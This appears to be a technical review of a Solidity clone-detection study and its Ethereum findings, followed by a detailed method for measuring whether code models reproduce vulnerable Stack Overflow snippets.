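The CCD score depends on which fingerprint comes first. If the snippet comes first, CCD measures how well each part of it matches something in the contract, and any other functions in the contract don't lower the score. If the contract comes first, its unrelated functions pull the average down, so a perfect copy of a short snippet inside a long contract would get a poor score. When CCD is used on a model's output, the snippet should come first, because models often wrap a requested function in a complete contract.

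Two parts of the snippet can also match best with the same function in the contract. If a snippet has two similar withdrawal functions, a contract with only one of them may still score highly.

### How many edits a threshold allows

A function whose fingerprint has *L* characters can have up to (1 − *t*) × *L* of them deleted or replaced and still meet a threshold of *t*. For a fingerprint of 100 characters, that allows 30 edits at a threshold of 0.7 and ten at 0.9. The limit is higher for insertions, at 42 characters for 0.7 and 11 for 0.9, because they increase the length that the formula divides by.

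The tokens in the table above average a little over two characters each, so the 0.9 threshold allows about five changed tokens in a function of that size, or roughly one short statement. Smaller functions can change much less. A function with a 17-character fingerprint can have only one edit at 0.9. Adding the word `require`, which takes two characters in the fingerprint, would lower its score to 89.

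The filter can reject some clones that would pass the score threshold. Replacing one character can break up to three N-grams, because each character can belong to three overlapping sequences. If someone replaces 13 separate two-character tokens in a 100-character function, the score is still 74, above the lower threshold. But each replacement breaks four N-grams, so 52 of the 98 are gone, and CCD discards the pair before calculating the score unless the candidate contains enough of the missing sequences elsewhere. At a threshold of 0.9, this can't happen to a snippet with a single function, since ten edits break at most 30 N-grams. At 0.7, many small scattered changes are more likely to hide a copy than one long insertion.

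### A guarded withdrawal

Weiss and colleagues illustrate the fingerprints with two versions of a small contract. Both have a constructor that records who created the contract, and a function that sends money to the caller. In the unsafe version, anyone can call it:

```solidity
function unsafeWithdraw(uint value) {
    msg.sender.transfer(value);
}
```

The safe version first checks that the caller is the owner:

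```solidity
function safeWithdraw(uint amount) {
    require(msg.sender == owner);
    msg.sender.transfer(amount);
}
```

Their fingerprints are:

```text
unsafe   TMQDZlrCnLVyLrmZl
safe     TMQDZl7QrCnLVy1noBDWrCnLVyLrmZl
```

The unsafe function's fingerprint has 17 characters and the safe function's has 31. The owner check accounts for the 14 extra characters, `7QrCnLVy1noBDW`, and everything else is the same. The edit distance is therefore 14, and δ is 100 × 17 ÷ 31, or about 55.

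The complete fingerprint of each contract also includes a short code for the contract itself (`DG`) and the constructor. Both are identical in the two versions and score 100, although the constructor comes last in one contract and first in the other. The average of 100, 100 and 55 is 85. If CCD's program leaves out the contract code and averages only the functions, the result is 77. With either calculation, the guarded contract counts as a clone of the unguarded one at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

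At the lower threshold, CCD matches a vulnerable snippet with a repaired version of it. This is reasonable for a clone detector, since the repaired version may well be an adapted copy.

Whether the higher threshold excludes a repaired copy depends on how the programmer wrote the repair. A programmer can put the same owner check in a modifier and add `onlyOwner` to the function's header. CCD renames the modifier to `m`, which should add a single character to the fingerprint. The function then scores 94 and the whole snippet 98, so CCD would accept the pair at 0.9, even though this repair is just as safe as the version it rejected.

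The figures for real contracts are consistent with this. He and colleagues ran a vulnerability scanner on the 472,663 pairs of contracts that scored above 70 in their bytecode comparison. The scanner flagged only one contract in 149,514 pairs, nearly a third of the total. It found the same types and numbers of flaws in both contracts in only 46,181 pairs, about 10%, and flagged neither contract in 206,671.

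The average creates a bigger problem than repairs do. Take a contract with the same constructor as before but no withdrawal function. Instead, it has a function that lets the owner change a limit:

```solidity
function setLimit(uint limit) {
    require(msg.sender == owner);
    max = limit;
}
```

If CCD treats the assignment in the last line as it treated the one in the constructor, the function's fingerprint is `TMQDZl7QrCnLVy1noBDWZuR`. It scores 57 against the unsafe withdrawal, slightly more than the guarded withdrawal did. The whole contract scores 86. At a threshold of 0.7, CCD would report that the contract contains a clone of a snippet about sending money, although the contract never sends money.

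This happens because the two easy parts of the snippet contribute 200 of the 210 points it needs. The function that contains the flaw only has to score 10, which almost any short function can do. The first part is the least informative because CCD renames every contract to `c`, so a plain contract declaration always matches. At 0.9, the function would have to score 70, and the limit-setting function would fail.

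A study of model output could avoid this by scoring only the function that contains the vulnerability. CCC already locates the flaw in the snippet. The owner's constructor and other standard parts could still support a finding of copying, but they could no longer produce a match without the flawed function.

The problem with undeclared types would be more visible if each function were scored on its own. If the safe withdrawal function appeared on a Q&A site without the rest of its contract, CCD could not determine the type of `owner` and would write `Zl` for `uint` where the complete contract has `oBDW` for `address`. Because of those four edits, the function would score 87 against an exact copy of itself and fail at 0.9. A researcher could prevent this by filling in the missing declarations before making the fingerprints, or by having CCD use the same placeholder for every variable, which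 would produce more chance matches.

### The honeypot benchmark

Weiss and colleagues tested CCD on 379 honeypots, fraudulent smart contracts that lure people into sending money with the promise of a return and then keep the money. Torres, a co-author, had helped collect and label these contracts in earlier work, which sorted them into nine types by the trick they use. Makers of honeypots often reuse a trick and slightly change the code around it, so the collection contains many near-copies.

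The researchers compared CCD with Monash University's *SmartEmbed*, which converts code into lists of numbers (embeddings) and measures how close they are. They used each tool to compare every contract with all the others. SmartEmbed used its developers' recommended threshold of 0.9, and CCD used 0.7.

| | SmartEmbed | CCD |
|---|---|---|
| True matches | 8,403 | 8,736 |
| False matches | 418 | 302 |
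| Precision | 95.26% | 96.66% |
| Recall | 24.65% | 25.63% |

CCD did slightly better than SmartEmbed on both measures, but the researchers had tried 75 combinations of settings for CCD on these same contracts and reported the one with the best balance, while SmartEmbed ran with a setting chosen elsewhere. This difference in tuning could easily explain a lead of one percentage point. The fairer conclusion is that CCD performed about as well as SmartEmbed, an established tool that can't process incomplete code.

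One type of honeypot, "hidden state update", supplies 6,912 of CCD's true matches, or 79%. Without it, CCD's precision is 92% and SmartEmbed's is 86%. Results for the other types vary a lot. CCD made no false matches among "hidden transfer" honeypots, while SmartEmbed made 108. For "balance disorder", however, a third of CCD's matches (104 of 314) were wrong.

### What the low recall means

The meaning of CCD's 26% recall depends on what the researchers counted as a true pair, which the paper doesn't define. Most likely, they counted any two honeypots of the same type. The results are arranged by type, and 8,736 matches at a recall of 25.63% imply about 34,000 true pairs among only 379 contracts, far too many for anyone to have checked by hand. If they did count pairs this way, CCD did not necessarily miss three copies out of four.

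On that reading, the benchmark measures whether two contracts use the same trick, not whether one was copied from the other. Two scammers can use the same trick in contracts they wrote separately. CCD would be correct to report no textual clone, but the pair would still count as a miss. CCD's recall for real copies is therefore probably higher than 26%. SmartEmbed's nearly identical recall fits this explanation, since two quite different tools both failed to find a textual resemblance in about three quarters of the pairs. This doesn't prove the explanation, because both tools ran with strict settings and could have missed many of the same edited copies.

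The labels may also distort precision. If someone copied most of a honeypot but swapped in a different trick, the two contracts would be clones with different labels, and the benchmark would record a false match. It would also count a CCD match as correct if two contracts of the same type looked alike only because they share standard code.

The high precision also depends on the unusual mix of contracts. If the researchers counted each pair in both directions, as their description suggests, they made 143,262 comparisons, of which about 24% were true pairs. In a search for reproduced snippets, nearly all comparisons will be between unrelated code. The 302 false matches amount to roughly 0.3% of the comparisons between honeypots of different types. At that rate, comparing one model output with all 4,596 vulnerable snippets would produce about 13 false matches. Ordinary code may resemble the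 snippets less than honeypots resemble each other, so the real number could be much lower, but the rate has to be measured on code known not to contain copies.

All 379 honeypots are also complete contracts, so the benchmark never tests whether CCD can find a short fragment inside a longer program, which is what it was built to do. A better test would insert snippets from the reference set into unrelated contracts, some unchanged and some with known edits, and count how many CCD finds. The researcher would know where every copy was and wouldn't have to guess which pairs are true.

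### Trading precision for recall

An appendix to the paper shows how the results change with N-grams of three, five and seven characters, and with values from 0.5 to 0.9 for both the filter and the match threshold. In the settings below, η stayed at 0.5.

| N-gram length | Match threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 98.5% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 96.7% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 61.8% | 61.8% |

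Of all the combinations, the first row has the highest precision and the last has the highest recall. The paper gives the same value, 0.617966, for precision and recall in the last row, so one of them may be a copying error. The text calls the precision at this setting "very low".

Moving from the middle row's threshold to the top row's removes about 190 false matches but loses nearly 1,700 true ones, which is worthwhile only if false matches are very harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 more than doubles true matches, from 8,736 to about 21,000. If the printed precision is correct, it also raises false matches from 302 to about 13,000.

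For the search of deployed Ethereum contracts, Weiss and colleagues raised the match threshold to 0.9 to get matches they could be confident in, and kept the other settings. They don't state the precision or recall of this combination. Its recall on the honeypots can't be higher than 25.6%, because a stricter threshold only removes matches. Its precision is probably higher than at 0.7, but not necessarily, since a stricter threshold can remove true matches as well as false ones.

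The best threshold for model output may be different again. A high threshold suits testing whether models repeat snippets almost word for word, provided the researcher has dealt with the undeclared types. A lower one would find more of the adapted copies, but also many functions that are similar only because Solidity programmers write the same few things repeatedly. A study can report results at several thresholds to show how much the answer depends on the choice, since changing the threshold only means filtering the same scores again.

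## What the matches in Ethereum contracts showed

For their main experiment, Weiss and colleagues took 323,328 contracts deployed up to 14 July 2023 from the Smart Contract Sanctuary, a public collection of Solidity source code. The collection holds only contracts whose source code is public on the website Etherscan, a small share of the more than 10 million Ethereum contracts reported in *I Know Who Clones Your Code* (2025).

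CCD found that 135,408 of these contracts (42%) contain code resembling at least one of the 18,660 snippets. This count includes contracts that match harmless snippets or predate the post they match, so it doesn't measure insecure copying.

### From matches to vulnerable contracts

Of the 4,596 snippets that CCC had flagged, CCD found 723 (16%) in at least one contract, using a match threshold of 0.9. Unflagged snippets appeared more often, at about 27% if the same threshold applied to them, so these matches give no sign that insecure code spreads more than other code.

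Excluding contracts older than the matching post left 602 of the 723 snippets, which matched 26,565 contracts. Many of these contracts were the same program deployed more than once. Removing duplicates that differed only in their comments left 24,451 contracts.

A close copy may have lost the flaw, so the researchers ran CCC on each contract, searching only for the type of flaw it had reported in the snippet. CCC finished 19,992 contracts within the limit of 30 minutes each. For those that timed out, the researchers limited how far CCC follows data through the program, except where a query looks for mitigations, because a shorter search there could miss a repair. This brought the number of analysed contracts to 21,047, and CCC flagged 17,852 of them, or 85%. It never finished the other 3,404, so it would have flagged between 73% and 87% of all 24,451 contracts.

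Weiss and colleagues state that the 17,852 contracts contain 616 of the 602 vulnerable snippets, which is impossible. They repeat the 616 in the abstract of the published version but use 602 in their conclusion, for the 24,451 matching contracts. Perhaps the 616 come from the 723 snippets they had before applying the date filter. The difference is small, and the intermediate results they released should resolve the discrepancy.

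The paper doesn't report how the contracts are spread across the snippets, which would be more useful to know. The 602 snippets matched an average of at least 40 unique contracts each, but a few could account for most of the total, as the empty `TrustManager` did in Android apps. One snippet also produced a large share of the matches in a search from *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* (2018), a study of Java code. The snippet, a list of characters that file names can't contain, produced 272 matches, or 48% of the total. Most of the matching files used the list for something else, and the researchers threw these matches out.

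### Which came first

If developers copy from Q&A sites, posts with more views should have more copies. The link should also be stronger for snippets that were probably new when someone posted them than for snippets already in circulation. Weiss and colleagues tested this on every snippet with at least one match, vulnerable or not, in three overlapping groups:

- "All snippets" counts every matching contract, whatever its date.
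- "Disseminator" snippets match at least one contract deployed after the post, and only those later contracts count.
- "Source" snippets are the disseminators that match no earlier contract at all.

For each group, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between a post's views and the number of unique contracts containing its snippet. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

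| Group | Snippets | Matching contracts | Correlation with views |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,524 | 135,408 | 0.036 |
| Disseminator | 3,963 | 113,308 | 0.139 |
| Source | 1,248 | 47,099 | 0.282 |

The correlations rise in the predicted order, and the last two are very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). This is limited evidence that Q&A posts influence what developers deploy, because even in the source group the ranking by views accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranking by contracts. The test also leaves out the 14,136 snippets with no match. Some of those had many views, and including them could change the correlations.

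The age of the posts could produce the same pattern without any copying. An older post has had longer to collect views, and developers have deployed more contracts since it appeared. In the disseminator and source groups, where only later contracts count, both views and matches tend to rise with age. The effect is weaker in the full group, where earlier contracts count too. Comparing posts of similar age would help separate the effect of age from that of copying, but the researchers didn't do this. They warn that outside factors could raise both views and matches, and that the question needs an analysis with more variables. Demand is an obvious factor, since a task that many programmers face will attract many readers and appear in many contracts.

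The source group still gives the study's best estimate of insecure copying. It contains 227 of the 602 vulnerable snippets. These 227 matched 4,828 unique contracts, and CCC flagged 3,754 of those, about a fifth of the 17,852 in the headline result.

### The manual check

The researchers then reviewed 100 of the flagged contracts by hand, each paired with a different snippet. For each pair, they checked whether the snippet was vulnerable, whether the contract was a clone of it, and whether the contract had the flaw.

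| What was really vulnerable | True clones | Not clones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet and contract | 48 | 15 | 63 |
| Snippet only | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Contract only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

CCD was right about 74 of the 100 pairs, CCC was right about 69 snippets, and only 48 pairs passed on all three questions. CCD's precision was likely to fall somewhat from the 96.7% it reached on the honeypots, but 26 wrong matches is a lot for the stricter threshold.

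Running CCC again on the contract didn't catch these errors. In 22 pairs, the contract was a true clone of a harmless snippet, and CCC had wrongly flagged both. In another 15, the snippet and the contract had the same type of flaw, but the reviewers didn't consider the code similar enough to be a clone.

Weiss and colleagues warn that the sample is small and "does not allow for extrapolation". How they drew it is as much of a problem as its size. They took equal numbers of pairs from each of DASP's ten categories where they could, probably 11 from each of nine and one from the tenth, which had only one snippet, but the flagged contracts are far from evenly divided among the categories. The last column below counts pairs in which CCC had wrongly flagged the snippet, the contract or both.

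| Category | Flagged contracts | Pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Short addresses | 7,738 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 6,974 | 9 |
| Front running | 5,898 | 10 |
| Denial of service | 3,524 | 6 |
| Time manipulation | 1,367 | 0 |
| Access control | 720 | 7 |
| Reentrancy | 240 | 4 |
| Bad randomness | 96 | 1 |
| Unchecked low-level calls | 11 | 0 |
| Unknown unknowns | 5 | 0 |

A contract can have several flaws, so the middle column adds up to more than 17,852. Arithmetic and front running account for almost half of all flags but only about a fifth of the sample, and nearly every pair checked in those two categories had a wrong label. The share of wrong labels among all flagged contracts could therefore easily be higher than the 37% in the sample. In all ten front-running errors, the flagged code was harmless and let one account spend another's tokens with permission. In seven of the arithmetic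 errors, the contract had a safety library that CCC didn't recognise, and in the other two, a newer compiler already prevented the overflow.

The reviewers found no errors in the largest category, short addresses. However, they were presumably confirming that the pattern was there, not that anyone could lose money, because preventing these attacks is up to the sender's software. Reentrancy, the flaw behind the DAO theft, accounts for only 240 contracts.

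### A third source for both texts

Even a perfect match between a snippet and a later contract doesn't prove that the developer copied the post. Both could come from a third source, such as a tutorial, a code library or an older contract. Weiss and colleagues accept that their method can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely, citing the Android study by Fischer and colleagues. Proving causation would require posting marked vulnerable code and seeing where it turned up, which they reject as unethical.

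The dates suggest that a third source is fairly common. Of the 4,524 snippets with a match, 3,276 (72%) matched at least one contract that was already on the blockchain when the post appeared. Some of these snippets probably come from programmers asking about contracts they had already deployed, and others are standard code that many people write the same way. A later developer could have found either kind of code without visiting the site. The same could be true of snippets in the source group, because the researchers looked for earlier copies only among the Sanctuary's contracts. A snippet taken from a GitHub project or from Solidity's documentation would still count as a source if no earlier contract in the collection contained it.

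Ethereum developers can copy code from many places besides Q&A sites. *Code Cloning in Smart Contracts* (2020) classed 79.2% of the contracts it studied as clones, and notes that developers are encouraged to reuse code from reputable sources such as OpenZeppelin, a widely used library. A study by He and colleagues found about 25,000 distinct vulnerable programs, which accounted for over 1.2 million deployed contracts when exact duplicates were included. Copying between contracts spreads those flaws without any need for a Q&A site. One developer may also copy code from a post, and dozens of others may then copy that developer's contract. Weiss and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but lightly edited copies would still count as separate cases of reuse from the post.

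Work on Java gives a better idea of how often Q&A code comes from elsewhere. For *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), researchers compared 72,365 snippets from accepted answers with 111 open-source projects and sorted the matches by hand, using code comments and the text of the posts. Of 606 distinct pairs, 153 showed evidence of copying from the project to Stack Overflow, and one showed the reverse. In another 109 pairs, the code came from an outside source, most often Java's own source code, and in 49 of these both the post and the project credited that source. Another 216 pairs were boilerplate, and 65 looked like copies but contained no clue to their origin.

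The ratio of 153 to one greatly exaggerates the imbalance. The researchers were looking for code that moved onto Stack Overflow, so they chose project versions from 2013 or earlier and compared them with a January 2016 copy of the site. But the 49 pairs with a shared source are the case that Weiss and colleagues call unlikely, and a tool that compares only text would report them all as clones.

Researchers sometimes can't tell where copied code came from. The same Java study found a faulty function from Hadoop, a data-processing system, in an accepted Stack Overflow answer and in two popular projects, deeplearning4j and Apache Hive. The researchers couldn't establish whether the projects' developers took it from Stack Overflow, another website or Hadoop itself.

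A link to Stack Overflow in the code is much better evidence of copying than a match alone. In the largest search in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, researchers looked for exact copies of Java snippets in 64,281 projects. After they excluded trivial code, code older than the post, and snippets that also existed elsewhere, 1,369 matches remained. Of these, 104 (7.6%) came with a link to Stack Overflow, which confirms that people copy from the site. The other matches are probably copies too, but this is inferred from the strict filters. Weiss and colleagues applied the date filter but did not check systematically for outside sources, and they report no search for links in the contracts.

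The same code often appears in several posts, and links can also show whether a study has picked the right one. Jallow and colleagues found that each matching section of a GitHub file resembled 3.2 Stack Overflow snippets on average. They chose between them using the date, the similarity and the popularity of the post, and preferred answers over questions. When they tried these rules on 315 sections with a link to an answer, they picked the linked post in 304. This shows that the rules work well when the code did come from Stack Overflow, but not how many of the unlinked sections came from there.

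### What carries over to a model

Dates can be compared the same way for models, using the end of training data collection instead of a contract's deployment date. A model can't have memorised a post written after that point, so any match with one must have another explanation, which makes these posts useful as a control. If a post is older, its date shows only that it could have been in the training data.

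Popularity applies less directly to models. Views matter for human copying because each viewer might paste the code, but they matter for a model only to the extent that popular snippets also appear in more places in the training data. If the researcher has access to that data, counting those copies would be a better test than counting views.

Some of the other evidence depends on how people behave and doesn't apply to a model. This includes surveys in which programmers admit to copying from Stack Overflow, the preference for answers over questions, and the assumption that a developer takes a piece of code from one post. A link in a model's output is also weak evidence that the model trained on the post, since it could have learned the link together with code from a GitHub file.

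The third-source objection also changes for models. A developer who took a function from OpenZeppelin may never have seen the matching post, in which case the match is not evidence of copying from a Q&A site. A model may well have trained on the library, the post and many contracts that contain the same function. Its output could be memorised whichever of them came first, but we can't tell from the text alone which one it learned from. Finding the original post may not help the model's developers much either, because if the snippet is also in 40 public contracts, deleting the post from the training data leaves those 40 copies.

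## Turning matches into a rate for a code model

No published study appears to have run CCD on a code model's output, but researchers have run similar checks with other tools. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), a study of ChatGPT and software licences, describes an earlier project in which researchers searched for clones of training data in the output of a T5 model trained on over two million Java methods.

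The closest fingerprint method is probably the one in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* by Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), which finds likely sources of model-written code. A neural network picks the 100 most similar pieces of code from a large collection, and Winnowing, an established fingerprinting method for detecting plagiarism, ranks them. Their main tests used fragments cut from The Stack v2, a public training set, so they knew the correct source of each one, but they only simulated a model's edits, by replacing some names with random strings. They state that their tool doesn't measure memorisation.

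In a study with CCD, the researcher would choose prompts, sample outputs from the model, parse them, match them against the reference set, and check whether each matching output still has the flaw.

### Choosing the prompts

The obvious prompts are the text of the original question, the opening lines of the snippet, and ordinary programming tasks. These prompts measure different things, so a study should report the results for each type separately.

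Prompting a model with the question's text lets the researcher estimate how often someone who asks the model instead of searching Stack Overflow gets the same insecure code. The researcher must first remove any code from the question, because a model can copy from its prompt. In an extreme case from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked an open model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others. It reproduced both groups at the same rate.

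Some vulnerable snippets are part of a question. Without the code, a question like "why does this function fail?" doesn't describe a task, so the researcher has to drop these snippets or write a description of what the code should do. A question's original wording may also make the model more likely to reproduce memorized code, since the training data could contain the question directly before the answer. Comparing results for the original wording and a paraphrase would show how much the exact wording matters.

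In research on memorisation, the standard prompt is the start of a training text, and the researcher checks whether the model continues with the rest. Meeus and colleagues use opening lines in this way for code. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, tested six models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on 25 recent Python projects. They cut 3,000 fragments of 100 tokens (here, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) from the projects and used the first 50 tokens of each as the prompt. A fragment counted as memorised if the model produced the other 50. Common, predictable fragments had the highest rates, and larger models memorised more.

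Prompting a model with the first half of an old Stack Overflow answer is the best way to find out what it has stored, but few people type such prompts, so the result is a poor estimate of how often users receive vulnerable snippets. The closest everyday case is a programmer who has written half a function and lets the editor complete it.

The prompt must not count towards the match either. Suppose the function's fingerprint has 100 characters, and 50 of them come from the opening lines used as the prompt. If the researcher fingerprints the prompt and continuation together, a continuation that adds another 50 characters needs only 20 of them to match to reach a threshold of 0.7, and 40 to reach 0.9. The researcher can avoid this by parsing the whole function, discarding the prompt's tokens, and comparing only what remains.

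Prompts for ordinary tasks show how a model behaves in normal use. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, gave nine open-weight models plain requests for 31 programming tasks, such as hashing a password or handling a file upload. He compared the resulting 411 programs with 117 Stack Overflow answers, using simple text patterns to detect secure and insecure practices. Five of the 12 model-written programs that ran a shell command used an option that can let a user inject extra commands, compared with one of the seven human answers that ran one. These numbers are very small, and the text patterns can't distinguish a copied answer from a common habit. Clone matching on the same programs could identify some of the copies.

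Measuring the rate on ordinary tasks also requires far more outputs than the 411 Rashidi collected. If one output in 200 reproduced a vulnerable snippet, a sample of that size would contain about two cases. Estimating a rate that low with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 20,000 independent outputs.

### From an output to a confirmed flaw

The researcher should sample outputs with the settings that users normally get, including the randomness, and record those settings and the exact model version. Chat models usually surround code with explanations, so the researcher then needs to extract the code blocks. Joining several blocks can create functions that the model never offered together, so it is safer to match each block separately and count the output once.

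CCD's relaxed grammar will probably accept most outputs, since models tend to write complete code. But it dates from 2024 and may reject newer syntax, and outputs that stop halfway through a function may also fail to parse. If 3% of outputs can't be parsed, a measured rate of 0.5% could mean anywhere from about 0.5% to 3.5% of all outputs, depending on how many of the unparsed ones contain a snippet. Researchers should report the parsing failures and inspect some of them by hand.

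The snippet goes first in each comparison, and only the function with the flaw counts, for the reasons given earlier. If the prompt came from a snippet, the researcher should record whether the output matches that snippet or a different one. If a model answers a question about lotteries with a known token-transfer function, the output may still be a copy, but it isn't evidence that the model memorized the lottery post.

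An output that matches an insecure snippet may no longer contain the flaw, so the researcher should use CCC to check it for the same type of flaw, as Weiss and colleagues did with deployed contracts. The study should record snippet matches and vulnerabilities separately, because a repaired copy reproduces the snippet but not the vulnerability.

CCC repeats its labelling errors on close copies and can miss a flaw that is still there, so people should review a random sample of the outputs it flags and another of those it clears. The reviewers shouldn't know which group an output came from, so that CCC's result can't influence their judgement. This review is necessary because only 48 of the 100 pairs in the Ethereum study passed every part of the manual check.

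### Three rates

The same outputs can produce three very different percentages. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 vulnerable snippets and collects 20 outputs for each, or 20,000 in total. Of these, 100 match the snippet their prompt was based on, and the matches cover 30 different snippets. The flaw is still present in 80 of the 100. CCC finds flaws in 8,000 of the 20,000 outputs, including those 80.

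| Rate | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet rate | Snippets reproduced at least once | Snippets tested | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Output rate | Outputs that match a vulnerable snippet | All outputs | 100 of 20,000 (0.5%) |
| Traced share | Insecure outputs that match a snippet with the same flaw | All insecure outputs | 80 of 8,000 (1%) |

A headline could truthfully use any of these numbers, and they differ by a factor of six.

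The snippet rate depends on how many outputs the researcher samples per snippet. A model that reproduces a snippet in one of every 1,000 outputs on average has a 2% chance of doing so within 20 outputs, but a 95% chance within 3,000. Two studies can only be compared if they sample the same number of outputs per snippet, or estimate the probability that a single output reproduces each snippet.

The output rate is closer to what users experience, provided the prompts resemble what users ask, but it can hide a very uneven distribution. In the example, the 100 matches could come from five snippets that the model reproduces every time or from 100 snippets that it reproduces once each. Outputs from one prompt are not independent evidence about the model as a whole, so when calculating the margin of error, the researcher should resample whole snippets with all their outputs instead of treating the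 20,000 outputs as separate experiments.

The traced share is the closest measure of where insecure code comes from. In the example, copying from known snippets accounts for at most about 1% of the insecure outputs, so removing those snippets from the training data would leave nearly all of the insecure outputs. The rest may come from general insecure patterns the model has learned, or from code it copied from GitHub or from posts missing from the reference set.

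This share also depends heavily on how "insecure" is defined. Do and colleagues checked model-written contracts for a broad set of known vulnerabilities and frequently found severe flaws. Using a count that broad as the denominator could make the traced share tiny, even if the model copied often. The numerator and denominator have to use the same checker and the same categories of flaw. The researcher should also calculate the share for each category, because a model could copy most of its reentrancy flaws and hardly any of its arithmetic ones.

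### The probability of reproducing a snippet

Even a snippet that a model has memorised usually doesn't appear in every output, because the model picks each token partly at random. Many measurements avoid this randomness with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. This gives one output per prompt, which either contains the snippet or doesn't. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues proposed instead calculating the probability that the model produces the snippet.

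Suppose the part of a snippet that follows the prompt consists of the tokens x₁ to x_T. The extraction probability is the chance that the model produces exactly these tokens:

p = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens so far. A researcher who can see these probabilities, as with an open-weight model, can calculate p exactly by running the model once over the whole text, without generating any outputs. If the model returns only text, the researcher has to sample outputs and count the matches.

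An exact match is too strict for code, where one changed name would spoil it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also study a near-verbatim version. It adds up the probabilities of every continuation v that differs from the original x by at most ε edits:

p_ε = sum of P(v | prompt) over all v with distance(v, x) ≤ ε

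They usually allow five edits in 50 tokens, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. They count a text as extractable if the probability is at least 0.001. To reach that over 50 tokens, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.87.

Counting near matches as well as exact ones can greatly raise the measured probability. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation. Greedy decoding missed it because picking the most likely token at each step led to a slightly different version. Allowing up to five edits raised the probability to at least 72%.

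Sampling can estimate either probability, but estimating a small one takes many outputs. If a match has probability p, the chance of seeing none in M outputs is (1 − p)^M. The middle column below follows from this formula. The last column gives the number of outputs needed for a standard error of a tenth of p.

| Probability of a match per output | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one match | Outputs for a reliable estimate |
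|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |

Taking 299 outputs for each of the 4,596 vulnerable snippets would produce nearly 1.4 million outputs. Even then, the researcher would probably miss most snippets that the model has a 0.001 probability of reproducing in any one output.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues reduce the computation needed with a method based on beam search. The program keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, keeps the best 20 of the results, and repeats. At the last step it keeps all 800 continuations and adds up the exact probabilities of those close enough to the original. The total can't be higher than the true near-verbatim probability under the same sampling settings, but it may be lower because the search discards some close variants. The method takes about as much computation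 as generating 20 sampled outputs. For one passage with a probability of about 1%, it recovered 89% of the value they had estimated from 10,000 samples.

One study tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in its training data, using 50 tokens of each as the prompt and the next 50 as the target.

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
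| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest for the same model and texts. In a check on 5,000 Wikipedia sequences newer than the training data, the rates stayed close to zero. These results are for encyclopedia articles, so they don't predict the rate for Solidity.

A limit of five token edits is also unsuitable for renamed code. If a variable occurs six times and the model renames it, the distance is at least six, so the output doesn't count as a match. CCD ignores renaming but is strict about changed numbers. The natural solution is to replace edit distance with CCD and add up the probabilities of all the continuations that CCD matches to the snippet.

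Beam search should work for this too. The basic version doesn't use the edit distance until the search is over, so a researcher could run CCD on the 800 final continuations instead of computing their edit distance. The target has to extend to the end of the function, or the continuations may not parse. A snippet that the model reproduces with many different sets of names would be harder to measure, because each set is a separate continuation and the search keeps only a few. No one appears to have combined beam search with CCD, so sampling a few hundred outputs for some of the snippets would be a sensible check.

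A model can also store text that it will almost never produce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a newer book by the same author, after removing the newer book's quotations from older texts. The model gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* higher probabilities than any passage of the newer book, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Both figures may matter for copyright, but the second kind of figure matters much more for insecure code, because a snippet that never appears in an output can't make anyone's program vulnerable.

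### Correcting for the detector's errors

CCD misses some copies and flags some code that isn't a copy, so the share of outputs it flags is not the true output rate. Two numbers are needed to correct it. Recall is the share of real reproductions that CCD flags, and the false-match rate is the share of other outputs that it flags by mistake. The flagged outputs are a mixture of the two:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-match rate

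Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-match rate) ÷ (recall − false-match rate)

Take an invented case with a true rate of 0.5%, a recall of 60% and a false-match rate of 0.5%. In 200,000 outputs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a snippet | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Doesn't | 995 | 198,005 | 199,000 |
| Total | 1,595 | 198,405 | 200,000 |

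The observed rate is 1,595 out of 200,000, or 0.80%, which is 60% too high. Only 600 of the 1,595 flags (38%) are correct, even though the detector wrongly flags just one unrelated output in 200. There are so many unrelated outputs that the false flags on them outnumber the correct ones. CCD's high precision on the honeypots is therefore weak evidence of its precision here.

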